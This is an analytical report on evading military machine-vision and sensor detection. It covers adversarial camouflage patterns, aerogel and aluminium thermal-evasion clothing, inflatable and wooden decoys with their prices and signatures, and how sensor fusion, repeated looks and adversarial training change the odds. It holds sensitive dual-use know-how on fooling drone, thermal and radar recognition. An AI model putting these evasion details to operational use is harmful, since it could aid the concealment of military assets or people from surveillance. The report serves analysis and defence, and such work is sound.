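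The 1:24 scale trial favoured the attack because the camera was only 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a real car. With the simulated camera used by Shrestha and colleagues, a 5-metre car would be about 300 pixels long at 12 metres and 30 pixels long at 120 metres. The trial shows that a printed pattern can work from many angles at close range, but a drone has to find its target from much farther away. Lou and colleagues also had complete knowledge of the detector they used. The pattern was far less effective in digital tests on two large models trained on much broader data, lowering AP from 90 to 74 on DINO and from 94 to 67 on GLIP.

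Clothing patterns computed to fool image recognition can look fairly ordinary. The Fraunhofer team scattered 256 points over a pattern and gave each a colour from a fixed camouflage palette. Every spot on the cloth takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular shapes like those on some military uniforms. The optimiser can only move the points, so it adjusts 512 numbers instead of the nearly 200,000 in a typical patch.

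When the team pasted the pattern as a square onto pictures of people, it lowered AP by only 2 to 6 points more than a random pattern of the same colours. When it covered all the clothing, the difference was 32 to 43 points. Replacing the whole palette while keeping the shapes cancelled the effect, and changing a single colour could reduce it by up to 17 points. An army therefore couldn't turn a forest uniform into a desert one by swapping the dyes without losing the effect, and fading or mud might also weaken it. The team left printing, colour matching and the movement of cloth for later work.

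Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, printed their camouflage pattern on clothes and had someone wear them. Their software steers the pattern towards military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow, and trains it on people of different sizes and in different poses. Without the variation in size, success in digital tests against Faster R-CNN fell from 93 to 59 percent. The same pattern hid people from YOLOv8 66 percent of the time and from YOLOv3 40 percent. They describe the printed clothes as effective in drone footage but give the rates only in a chart, for one wearer. They designed the pattern for cameras 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so it may not work against a drone overhead.

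*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack*, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, describes software that copies the look of a vehicle's immediate surroundings onto the vehicle, then adjusts the result to lower the detector's score. On aerial pictures at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, it was much more effective than the two patch methods it was compared with, which left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 89 or more. When general-purpose AI models were asked whether a picture contained a vehicle, the camouflage cut their accuracy from 96 to about 11 percent.

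The software produces a new paint scheme for every photograph, so, as its developers acknowledge, a moving vehicle would need continual repainting. Their alternative matches the vehicle to something common in that type of scene, such as trees for a car park, so that one style can be used in many places. This weakened the attack somewhat on Faster R-CNN, where AP fell to 27.5 instead of 18.3, but strengthened it slightly on the other detector they targeted. The software still edits each picture separately and doesn't model the vehicle in three dimensions, so it hasn't produced one fixed coat of paint that works from every side.

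The developers also asked people which method made a vehicle best match the reference area. Participants chose the developers' method 53 percent of the time when matching immediate surroundings and 85 percent when matching scene types, more often than either of two rival methods. Its colours and textures therefore matched better, but the study didn't test whether a drone operator would overlook the vehicle. That would require people to search pictures without knowing whether a vehicle was there.

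## Inflatable, wooden and powered decoys

Volunteers in western Ukraine built fake launchers for the Stugna, an anti-tank missile, out of metal, wood and plastic drainpipe. The first ones cost about $100 each and later ones $30, according to Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion*. Inflatable decoys from the Czech company Inflatech can cost up to $100,000, according to CBS News' *Inflatable Tanks, Missiles* (2023). A tank is much bigger than a missile launcher, but that probably explains only part of the price difference, since buyers also pay for each extra sensor the decoy has to mislead.

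### What a decoy has to reproduce

To fool an ordinary camera, a decoy needs the right outline, size and colours, and how much detail it needs depends on the distance. Fiorenza (2023), writing for the defence publisher Janes, gives Inflatech's own figures for its Leopard 2A4 decoy tank: an "optical granularity" of 0.2 metres, a thermal one of 0.6 metres and an electronic one of 4 metres. If granularity means the smallest detail that the decoy reproduces, a camera can record detail the decoy lacks only when each pixel covers less than 20 centimetres. The simulated camera in Shrestha and colleagues' tests would reach that resolution below about 140 metres. Inflatech claims that the tank looks real to an RQ-20, a small reconnaissance drone, from about 1,500 metres. To show the missing detail from that distance, a camera would need about ten times the simulated camera's magnification, which a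 zoom lens might provide.

An inflatable decoy of the right height casts the right shadow, whereas a painted one casts none. Russia has painted the shapes of fighter jets on its airfields. In Business Insider's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024), the airpower analyst Justin Bronk said the likely aim was to divert attack drones that use simple cameras to recognise aircraft shapes. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a real tail 6 metres high throws a shadow about 10 metres long, or about 35 pixels in a satellite picture at 0.3 metres per pixel. A painted shadow would be correct for only a short time each day.

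Imitating heat costs more because it needs power. A surface in light wind loses very roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air. Keeping 2 square metres of fake engine deck 20 degrees above the air therefore takes about 400 watts, or nearly 5 kilowatt-hours over a 12-hour night. Somebody has to bring a generator or a heavy battery and keep it running. A constant temperature isn't quite realistic either, since a real engine cools after the vehicle parks. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, notes that decoys often fail to give off heat that is consistent or dynamic enough to mislead advanced sensors.

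Plain fabric reflects little radar, so the maker has to add metal. Kyiv Post reports that Inflatech's decoys contain metallic fibres. A strong echo may be enough to fool a simple radar, but synthetic aperture radar (SAR) also reveals an object's geometry and internal structure. *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, published by the radar satellite operator ICEYE, reports that a shape that looks like a tank to a person can look like something else to SAR.

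Real air-defence radars and command posts transmit, so a decoy that doesn't will look odd to an enemy who listens for radio signals. Forces News suggests using electronic equipment to make false transmissions and smoke machines to imitate exhaust fumes.

An inflatable decoy is too light to leave the tracks that a tank weighing tens of tonnes leaves on soft ground. An article on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, *Росія отримала нові приманки для українських дронів*, lists missing tracks among the signs that give Russian decoys away, along with a gun barrel that appeared to be deflating in one video. It adds that Russian troops can make false tracks, which takes labour but hardly any material.

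Movement is the hardest of these to add cheaply. Kyiv Post describes Inflatech decoys on small tracked platforms that an operator steers by radio and GPS. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine’s decoy tanks trick Russian forces* describes "active dummies", tank-shaped frames on civilian trucks, which the Kyiv company TEMERLAND is developing. Another Ukrainian manufacturer built its copy of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, on a real truck, and an insider said that only the sound of the gears gave it away.

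A decoy's success depends as much on who or what interprets the image as on the sensor. In Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces put some decoys, including inflatable bridges, in places with no roads or other infrastructure, which Robitaille says made them less credible. An analyst would question a bridge in such a place, but a detector that relies mainly on the object's own pixels might still report it. A decoy that is too easy to see can also arouse suspicion, so crews sometimes partly hide them. A fake Leopard tank under camouflage netting drew a Russian strike in Ukraine's Donetsk region in 2024.

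### Prices and what they include

The newest price reports concern Chinese suppliers. In November 2026 The Daily Telegraph found sellers offering inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers on Chinese and Russian trading sites. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields* repeats the newspaper's finding that some aircraft replicas cost only several hundred dollars. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, puts the price of high-end inflatable armoured vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000. Its author served in Ukraine and is a founder of a decoy company.

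| Decoy | Price | Date of report | Source | Signatures covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Stugna launcher | $100, later $30 | 2024 | Euromaidan Press, from the volunteers who built them | Visible |
| Chinese inflatable aircraft | Several hundred dollars for some models | November 2026 | TechRadar, from The Daily Telegraph | Visible; sellers advertise heat and radio signatures on certain models |
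| Gerbera and Parodiya decoy drones | Under $10,000 | 2026 | War on the Rocks | Radar return, flight |
| High-end inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000–100,000 | 2026 | War on the Rocks | Not itemised |
| Conventional decoys in general | €30,000–150,000 | January 2025 | Robitaille | Not itemised |
| Inflatech models | Up to $100,000 | March 2023 | CBS News | Visible, heat and radar, according to the maker |

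For the price of one top Inflatech model, an army could buy more than 300 Chinese replica aircraft at $300 each. But TechRadar doesn't say that the cheapest replicas include heat or radio equipment, so the lowest price may not cover those features.

Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę* describes an advertisement by the Chinese manufacturer Gauss in which a woman called Shina says she received an order for 500 tank-shaped inflatables. She says the customer then wanted heating pads and metallic paint, and later jets, missile trucks and radar vehicles. An advertisement is weak evidence that the order existed, but the sequence makes sense for a buyer who first wants to fool cameras and then has to fool thermal imagers and radar too.

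Some made-up prices show how the additions build up:

| Added feature | Extra cost | Total per decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Painted fabric hull and blower | $500 | $500 |
| Heating pads and generator | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Metallic coating and reflectors | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Radio transmitter | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Remote-controlled tracked platform | $20,000 | $25,000 |

On these figures, making a decoy move costs four times as much as everything else combined. An army that expects only daytime camera drones could buy 50 plain hulls for the price of one complete decoy. It could also mix types. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister for strategic industries, gave the example of ordering nine decoys to conceal newly supplied Archer guns: three inflatable, three plywood and three high-fidelity.

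How much Russia has spent on Chinese decoys is unknown. The Telegraph found imports worth at least $121.8 million under the customs code that makers of inflatables use, but the code also covers camping equipment, sporting goods and swimming pools. Interia's summary is therefore wrong to present roughly that sum as Moscow's spending on dummy weapons. The only narrower figure comes from El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"*, which cites Russian media reports that the country spent at least 48 million roubles on inflatable decoys in 2021. TechRadar converts this to almost $600,000.

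### Advertised and tested performance

Nearly everything in the table's last column comes from sellers. Gauss calls its products combat-tested and says they can mislead radar, but Glavcom notes that nobody has independently confirmed how well all the models work in combat. Forces News says of Chinese decoys that "they're not considered that convincing", but doesn't say who holds that view.

Rusbal, a balloon company that supplies the Russian defence ministry, also says its inflatables are extremely hard to tell from real weapons by radar or satellite, according to The Moscow Times' *Army Considers Inflatable Tanks and Planes*. The Seattle Times' *A new weapon in Russia’s arsenal, and it’s inflatable* described a Rusbal inflatable MiG-31 as lifelike from as close as 300 yards, but this refers only to how it looks to the eye. Sandboxx repeats an online account's claim that built-in heat packs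 make Russian decoys especially effective at night.

The older military trials are better evidence, although they tested people. According to a 1999 US Army manual quoted by Robitaille, camouflage, concealment and deception "greatly reduced correct target attacks" in trials from the 1980s and 1990s, particularly when decoys were part of the plan. In a 1987 NATO exercise, a decoy that imitated several signatures misled a helicopter pilot at only 200 metres and delayed the identification of real threats, although one pilot is a very small sample.

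Broader estimates of the benefit have less evidence to support them. China's armed forces have claimed that decoys can increase survivability by up to 40 percent, and experts cited by Euromaidan Press expect systematic use to cut equipment losses by 30 to 50 percent, but neither figure comes with trial results. The second also depends on systematic use, which Ukraine hadn't achieved by early 2024, when the idea of a camouflage company in every brigade had not been carried out.

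### Crew, transport and losses

Inflatables are light for their size. Fiorenza reports that Inflatech's Leopard decoy weighs 44 kilograms and that two people can put it up or pack it away in 10 minutes, using a small petrol or diesel engine to inflate it. CBS News reports that a fake tank weighs up to 100 kilograms and takes a crew of four 10 minutes to inflate. The two reports may describe different models. Rusbal's inflatable Su-27 fighter is much heavier, at 250 kilograms.

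Moving an inflatable tank therefore takes 40 to 80 person-minutes, half to pack it and half to put it up again, plus the drive. At the $15 an hour assumed earlier for a soldier, that labour costs $10 to $20. This is small compared with a $100,000 purchase price, but a few dozen moves would cost more than a $500 hull. A crew that never moves its decoy avoids this expense, but drone footage may show that it has been in the same place for a week.

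Wood is cheap but awkward to carry. Some Ukrainian Leopard replicas are made of solid panels and need a military truck to move them. Cruder fakes, such as a BMP-1 infantry vehicle made of canvas over a wooden frame, may mislead a distant reconnaissance drone but probably not a close observer. Unlike an inflatable, a wooden decoy holds its shape without a blower. Inflatech says its inflatable Leopard is stable in winds of up to 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour), so a storm could put an inflatable out of use.

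Loss rates are much harder to find than weights. India TV reports that Russian inflatables survive minor damage from bullets or explosions, but a direct missile hit will destroy almost any decoy. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel and mining group, said in August 2023 that it had made more than 250 fake radars and howitzers, and that Russia had destroyed one of the radars. Calculating a loss rate would also require knowing how many of the decoys were deployed and for how long.

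Replacing destroyed decoys also depends on how fast they can be made. Inflatech was making up to 50 a month in 2023, for all its customers. If inflatables diverted 40 strikes a month and each strike destroyed one, replacing them would take four fifths of that output.

A decoy may need equipment to imitate its own destruction. Ukrainian requirements include simulators of explosions and fires, because the enemy will recognize a fake if a launcher that appeared to be full of rockets collapses quietly after a hit. The enemy can then save its next missile and keep the pictures on file.

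### When a decoy pays for itself

When the enemy fires an expensive missile at a decoy, the missile costs far more than the decoy. An Iskander-M ballistic missile costs about $3 million, at least 30 times as much as the most expensive Inflatech model. Inflatech's chief executive told CBS News that he wins economically even if the enemy spends only four times the decoy's price to destroy it.

Small drones have changed this cost comparison. War on the Rocks cites a Ukrainian commander's figure of $400 for a mass-produced first-person-view attack drone, excluding a specific sensor and the explosive. A $10,000 inflatable would have to draw 25 of these drones before the enemy had spent as much as its owner, and it would probably not survive that many. The $30 Stugna decoy costs less than a single drone. The article argues that a decoy meant to exhaust such drones should cost a fraction of $400,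 even with a heat or radio signature, and says that nobody has documented an emitter that cheap in use.

The cost advantage of a flying decoy depends on which weapon shoots it down. Russia mixes unarmed drones with armed ones to overwhelm air defences, a practice that Associated Press' *Operation False Target* investigated. The foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya carry a Luneburg lens, which focuses radar waves and sends them back, so that a small drone returns a much stronger echo. A decoy costs just under $10,000, far less than an interceptor missile at several hundred thousand dollars or more, but almost four times as much as Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor.

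A decoy's value depends on the real vehicles it saves as well as the price of the weapons it draws. If a strike on the decoy would otherwise have had probability s of destroying a vehicle worth V, the decoy saves s × V on average. A $20,000 decoy that draws one strike breaks even if that strike had a one-in-five chance of destroying a $100,000 truck. A crude decoy might draw such a strike among trucks on a busy road, but in an empty field it may only attract a drone that had no other target.

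### Reported strikes on decoys

In the best-known case, from August 2024, Russia said its forces had tracked down and destroyed a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher in the Sumy region after it fired a salvo. According to Kyiv Post, the forces lost sight of the launcher when it drove off, and a drone then appeared to find it among trees a few kilometres from the village of Chervona Dibrova. They called in an Iskander-M missile. Praise the Steph, a blogger in Prague, said the missile had hit an inflatable M270 made by Inflatech.

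TVP World, a Polish broadcaster, treated the blogger's account as unconfirmed and attributed the mistake to Russian drone operators. Neither outlet mentions automatic recognition. If the account is true, the inflatable fooled people who were looking for a launcher they had just lost, and such people are about the easiest for a decoy to fool.

| Fake target | Weapon used | Who calls it a decoy | Who or what chose the target |
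|---|---|---|---|
| HIMARS launchers, 2022 | At least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, $6.5 million each | The Washington Post | Observers reported some decoys' positions |
| Patriot launchers and radar near Yuzhne, July 2024 | Iskander-M | Ukraine's air force commander; Russia claimed real ones | Not reported |
| M270 in the Sumy region, August 2024 | Iskander-M | The blogger; Russia claimed a real one | Drone operators |
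| Leopard 2A4 in the Donetsk region, 2024 | Lancet attack drone | Forbes | Not reported |
| F-16 at Kanatove airfield | BM-35 attack drone | Open-source analysts; Russia claimed a real one | Not reported |

None of these reports attributes the choice of target to a model. A Lancet or BM-35 strike might have involved some automatic recognition, but a video of the impact can't show whether it did.

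Both sides also have reasons to mislead. An army that has lost a Patriot launcher would rather call it a decoy, and the attacker would rather claim a launcher than admit it spent a $3 million missile on a decoy. Decoys that nobody attacked leave no strike video, so a list of strikes is poor evidence of how often decoys work. Some failures are recorded, as when a Ukrainian drone filmed what looked like a group of Russian T-72 tanks and a closer look showed that they were inflatable.

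### Why a decoy needs no access to the model

Unlike a computed patch, a decoy reproduces the features that the model is meant to detect. If the decoy and the real vehicle produce the same images, no detector can distinguish them, whatever its architecture or weights.

Real decoys are imperfect, and the argument can allow for that. Let r be the detector's recall on real vehicles and a the share of decoys that it reports as real. Let δ measure how different the two kinds of picture are: it is the largest gap, over every possible set of pictures, between the chance that a real vehicle produces a picture in the set and the chance that a decoy does. The pictures that the detector reports as vehicles are one such set, so

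a ≥ r − δ

If δ is 0.10, a detector with 70 percent recall must accept at least 60 percent of the decoys as tanks, and one with 95 percent recall must accept at least 85 percent. A better detector may therefore accept a good decoy more readily than a poor detector, which would miss many decoys for the same reasons it misses real tanks.

The formula also limits what retraining can achieve. With δ at 0.10, a detector that mistakes only half of the decoys for real vehicles can find at most 60 percent of the real ones. To do better, a defender needs pictures in which decoys and real vehicles differ more, taken from closer up or with another kind of sensor.

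Changing a detector's confidence threshold doesn't help against a perfect copy. If 10 real launchers and 30 perfect copies stand in the same area, and the detector makes no other mistakes, about a quarter of its reports will be of real launchers at any threshold, because raising the threshold removes real launchers and copies in equal proportion.

A builder with a copy of the detector can still save money by testing decoys on it. The tests might show that a bare plywood launcher works without wheels or heating pads. Without a copy, the builder has to guess which details matter. Something no person would notice, such as the shine of nylon, may cause the network to reject a fake that would convince a pilot.

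### Recognition systems and decoys

The Danish armed forces and ICEYE tested decoys and concealment methods against satellite radar in June 2026. Some of the decoys were metal and designed to reproduce the radar echo of real equipment. ICEYE says telling decoys from real equipment depends on image quality, repeated passes at different beam angles, and recognition software that can detect fine differences. Both parties kept useful data, the Danes to improve their protection and ICEYE to refine its classification models.

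ICEYE's account doesn't include the number of metal decoys the software accepted as real or the number of real vehicles it rejected. A Danish general said the company had shown that radar can distinguish targets day and night. But without both numbers, an outsider can't estimate δ or judge whether a metal decoy is worth its extra weight. ICEYE also sells the service that the event promoted.

Using decoys to fool automatic classifiers on the battlefield is still mostly a proposal. A War on the Rocks article gives a first-hand account of Russian soldiers reacting to a fake radio call at Pokrovsk, but it presents decoys that mislead automated classification as the writer's own idea. According to the article, a new fake signature should work until the enemy trains its models on confirmed examples, which will probably not take long.

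A very good decoy may keep working for longer, because people have to label the examples used to retrain the model. They can easily label a striped truck as a truck, but if a decoy fools them, it enters the training data as a real vehicle and trains the model to accept similar decoys. If a strike leaves plywood wreckage, they can correct the label, so strikes on decoys waste the attacker's missiles but also help improve its model.

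Russia seems to be trying the idea anyway. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, imitating the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN thinks the mannequins are probably meant for the Hornet and similar drones with machine vision, but says there is no reliable data on whether they work. They would presumably also be worth trying against a human pilot.

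*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) compares imitation with a computed pattern more directly, in a test at sea of how an uncrewed attack boat might get past shore cameras. Computed patches on the hull suppressed detection in up to 29 percent of attempts, but never made the system classify the boat as harmless. A physical disguise could get past both the camera and a radar check that something was there. The disguised boat relies on imitation, as a decoy does, but it is a real weapon made to look like a harmless craft.

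Reifschneider then tested whether a boat's movement fit its appearance, using recorded tracks of harmless traffic and simulated attacks. For boats that looked recreational and headed straight for the target from within 4 nautical miles, a check on how fast they were closing in flagged 94 to 95 percent at 15 to 20 knots. A check on speed alone flagged 12 percent. An attacker can avoid both checks by approaching slowly and at an angle, but this gives the defender more time. Used together, the checks raised false alarms on 4.9 percent of harmless traffic overall and 12.3 percent of recreational boats.

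## How other sensors, repeated looks and human review raise the cost

A truck with a printed patch on its roof still has a warm engine and a metal body, so a thermal camera or a radar may find it when an ordinary camera doesn't. How much this helps the defender depends on the fusion rule, which combines several sensors' reports into one decision.

### Fusion rules

Suppose a defender has three sensors. If the software reports a vehicle whenever any one of them detects it, the attacker has to defeat all three to hide the vehicle. If the software reports a vehicle only when all three detect it, defeating one is enough. A decoy, by contrast, has to fool only one sensor under the first rule but all three under the second.

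Let p be the chance that the attacker fools any one sensor, whether by hiding a real vehicle or by faking one. The percentages below assume that p is 70 percent and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of hiding a vehicle | Chance that a decoy gets reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | p³ = 34% | 1 − (1 − p)³ = 97% |
| Two of three must agree | 3p² − 2p³ = 78% | 3p² − 2p³ = 78% |
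| All three must agree | 1 − (1 − p)³ = 97% | p³ = 34% |

A majority vote among sensors helps the defender only if the attacker fools each sensor less than half the time. The vote cuts an attacker's success rate of 30 percent per sensor to 22 percent overall, but raises a rate of 70 percent per sensor to 78 percent.

Most patches affect only one sensor. Suppose a patch hides a truck from the camera 70 percent of the time, and the radar misses 10 percent of trucks anyway. If the two sensors miss independently, the truck escapes only 7 percent of the time when a detection by either sensor is enough, but 73 percent of the time when both must detect it. Real sensors share some weaknesses (a tree can block an ordinary and a thermal camera at once), so when either sensor is enough, targets usually escape more often than this calculation predicts.

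### RAND's camera, radar and signals

Zhang and colleagues imagined a defender who uses a camera, a synthetic aperture radar and intercepted radio signals to find a valuable vehicle. They concluded that combining the three would probably defeat most computed attacks, because a printed patch can't fool a radar or a radio receiver. But they studied the sensors separately and didn't measure how often an attacker could fool all three at once.

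For radar, they simulated corner reflectors, three-sided metal shapes that send radar pulses straight back and appear as bright spots. They trained a detector on radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle, then digitally added the echo of a one-foot-wide reflector to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent. A detection counts towards this score only if it has the right vehicle type and an accurate box, so some of the drop may come from vehicles that the detector found but misidentified.

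Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect, which suggests that the detector rarely mistook a bare reflector for a vehicle. After the researchers retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, its score recovered to 56 percent. They call reflectors cheap and portable but consider them a poor way to hide, since a bright spot attracts attention and may prompt the defender to send a camera. They expect that larger reflectors could obscure a whole scene, but didn't test any.

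A transmitter could add false echoes anywhere in a radar picture and fool people as well as software. But it would need to track the radar very accurately, so building one would be a different and probably much more expensive project.

For signals, the RAND team tested only software that identifies speakers in intercepted speech. Adding static cut its accuracy from 82 to 56 percent, and lowering the volume cut it to 75 percent. Recordings altered in these simple ways were clearly separate from normal ones in a statistical plot, so a defender with enough recordings could probably detect the tampering. The computed attack was harder to detect, but it stopped working when the researchers sent it by radio.

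The tests do not include the cheapest way to defeat a signals sensor, which is to stop transmitting. Radio silence costs no money, but it cuts the crew off from its commanders. Under a rule that requires all three sensors to agree, a truck could avoid detection by switching off its radio.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against simple majority voting, because one unusual case can defeat several sensors at once. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly as she walked her bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement.

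The crash is weak evidence about voting, since the car's software apparently relied on whichever sensor had made the latest detection. It better supports the team's other recommendation, that fusion software should keep a continuous record of each object even when its label changes. US accident investigators reported that Uber's later software, which kept such a record, would have prevented the collision.

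### Hiding from thermal cameras

To hide from a thermal camera, an attacker has to change a surface's temperature or its material. Early attacks used heat sources. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021) describes a board of light bulbs that cost less than $5. Later designs mostly use passive materials, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes.

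Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, fixed 36 squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, inside an ordinary sunscreen coat. Each square blocks body heat and shows up as a dark patch in a thermal image, while the coat looks normal to the eye. Software set only the squares' positions and angles, which took about six hours on a server with eight graphics cards.

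Eight volunteers wore the coat 3 to 7 metres from the camera. The YOLOv9 detector missed them in 80 percent of indoor pictures and 77 percent of outdoor ones. With randomly placed squares, it missed them in 27 and 23 percent, respectively. The computed layout therefore added about 54 percentage points to the miss rate, far more than the computed roof decals added against object detectors.

Other designs take even less skill to wear. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used warming and cooling pastes that anyone can buy. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) reports a success rate above 80 percent at most distances and angles, without access to the target model. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports a success rate above 90 percent against both pedestrian and vehicle detectors.

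| Design | Stated cost or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | Under $5 | Detection performance 34% lower |
| Insulated clothing with a pattern like a QR code | Seven people over 15 days | Detection performance 65% lower |
| Insulating patches | Half an hour to make | Success above 90% |
| Aerogel coat | One sheet of aerogel, 1.5 m square | Success 77–80% |

The results for the bulbs and the QR-code clothing come from *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). If seven people worked eight-hour days for 15 days at the $15 an hour assumed earlier, the clothing would cost $12,600 in labour. The aerogel coat is much cheaper to produce in quantity, because one sheet yields 625 squares, enough for 17 coats.

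Weather and distance limit how well the coat works. Above about 30 °C, the aerogel is nearly as warm as the wearer and the pattern fades. With the simulated camera used by Shrestha and colleagues, a 6-centimetre square would be about 6 pixels wide at 7 metres and less than half a pixel wide at 100 metres. The coat could plausibly protect a soldier from a camera at a gate, but a drone at normal height would record little of its pattern. An army would need much larger shapes to fool the drone, and a person has limited room for them.

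### Two bands at once

A single object can fool both an ordinary and a thermal camera if its material affects both. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues cut patches in computed shapes from white aerogel, which contrasts with the wearer's clothes and blocks body heat. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the person. When the wearer faced the cameras at 4 metres, the patches succeeded in 73.5 percent of frames. The success rate was 71 percent at 6 metres, 57 percent outdoors and 46.5 percent when the wearer turned 30 degrees. In digital tests, simple shapes such as circles and squares succeeded only about 5 percent of the time.

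In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a shirt and trousers from printed fabric and thin aluminium film to evade detectors that use both visible and thermal images. Each 25-millimetre square carries either a printed colour or film, so enlarging the thermal pattern leaves less room for the visible one. Five volunteers wore the clothes 2 to 15 metres from a phone and a thermal camera, at all angles.

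| How the detector uses the two cameras | Computed clothes | Random pattern | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the images first | 73.5% | 15.6% | 57.9 |
| Merges them partway through the network | 76.5% | 21.5% | 55.0 |
| Merges the two sets of predictions | 79.2% | 15.3% | 63.9 |
| Ordinary camera alone | 61.2% | 8.8% | 52.4 |
| Thermal camera alone | 64.4% | 9.7% | 54.7 |

The fused detectors missed the wearer more often than either single-camera detector did. Each row used a different model, so fusion may not be the cause, but the results show that a second camera doesn't automatically make a detector harder to fool. If a defender ran the two single-camera detectors side by side and accepted a report from either, the wearer would escape in about 39 percent of frames if the detectors' errors were independent. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the figure could be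 anywhere from 26 to 61 percent.

An attacker who doesn't know the fusion design can fail by optimising for the wrong one. In digital tests, clothes optimised against a fused detector fooled the single-camera pair no more than 1 percent of the time. Clothes optimised against all the designs together fooled that pair 96 percent of the time, and fooled four detectors left out of the optimisation 76 to 99 percent of the time. Keeping the fusion design secret therefore offers little protection against an attacker who prepares for several designs.

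Published success rates may also fall when another team repeats the test. Zhu and colleagues had volunteers hold a patch from *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), a follow-up to the aerogel work. The patch succeeded only 21 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 9 to 20 percent for ordinary clothes. Viewing angle probably explains part of the drop, because the new test filmed people from every side and a flat patch works mainly from the front.

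The evidence for vehicles viewed from drones is more recent and entirely simulated. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) combines materials such as polished aluminium and ceramic, which give off different amounts of heat at the same temperature. On a public set of drone pictures, the patch hid vehicles from five detectors in 64 to 82 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 11 percent for random patches. It succeeded 54 to 59 percent of the time across simulated snow, desert and city scenes. An earlier design, *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023), puts a cold patch behind a printed poster. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the same drone pictures, it succeeded 21 to 32 percent of the time.

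The patch can cover up to 30 percent of the box around the vehicle. On a truck that fills a box 8 metres by 2.5 metres, that would be up to 6 square metres of metal and ceramic.

It may also work less reliably than the simulation suggests. Huang and colleagues calculate a material's thermal brightness from the heat it gives off, on the grounds that this outweighs reflected heat when the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings. With reflections included, the difference in brightness between two materials on the same vehicle is roughly

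(ε₁ − ε₂) · σ · (T⁴ − Tₛ⁴)

Here ε is how readily each material gives off heat, σ is a physical constant, T is the vehicle's temperature and Tₛ is the temperature of whatever the surface reflects. The pattern disappears when the two temperatures match. A roof under a clear, cold sky would probably keep its pattern, but a parked truck under low cloud might lose most of it.

Attacks on radar recognition are much less developed than attacks on camera recognition. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that nobody had yet physically demonstrated one against synthetic aperture radar, and that most designs still rely on simulated corner reflectors. An attacker who wants to hide from both cameras and radar therefore has no tested pattern to copy.

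### Repeated looks

In digital tests against the detector Faster R-CNN, the aerogel patch by Wei and colleagues succeeded 69 percent of the time. To stay hidden through several looks, a target has to escape every one of them. If the looks are independent, the chance of escaping five is

0.69⁵ = 0.16

or 16 percent. To have an even chance of escaping five looks, a pattern would need to work 87 percent of the time on each.

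Successive video frames aren't independent, because the truck's angle, lighting and distance hardly change between them. A simple model is to assume that each frame repeats the previous result with probability r and otherwise produces a fresh one. The chance of staying hidden through n frames is then

p · [r + (1 − r) · p]ⁿ⁻¹

With p at 0.69 and r at 0.9, the truck escapes detection in five successive frames 61 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent if the frames were independent. Over five seconds, or 150 frames, its chance falls to 0.6 percent. Similarity between frames therefore only delays detection, as long as something in the scene eventually changes. If a drone hovers over a parked truck in steady light, r may be close to 1, and minutes of filming could add no new information.

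The same problem affects the published success rates. Wei and colleagues recorded each physical setting for 20 seconds and counted about 200 frames. Those frames amount to far fewer than 200 independent trials, so the difference between 73.5 percent at 4 metres and 71 percent at 6 metres may be due to chance.

A defender can get more independent looks by changing the angle, the height or the time of day. Zhang and colleagues suggest an easier option: resize each picture several times and run a detector at every size, because many patches work only at a particular scale. This should work best against patches computed at a single size, and less well against patches whose size was varied during optimisation, as Du and colleagues did.

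Extra looks help decoys if one detection is enough for a report, because each look is another chance to fool the detector. A defender can require, say, three detections in five looks, but this makes hiding easier again.

### Patch detection and adversarial training

Patch detection looks for the pattern, for example by finding areas with an unusual amount of fine detail, and then removes it or raises an alert. Adversarial training adds attacked pictures with correct labels to the detector's training set. Both are cheap to apply across a fleet of drones once the software exists.

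Defences against these attacks have had modest results. In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, adversarial training cut the aerogel patch's success rate from 73 to 50 percent, and smoothing the images cut it to 64 percent. Zhu and colleagues tested their two-band clothing against eight defences, including adversarial training and three recent methods designed for patches, and the clothing still succeeded at least 70 percent of the time.

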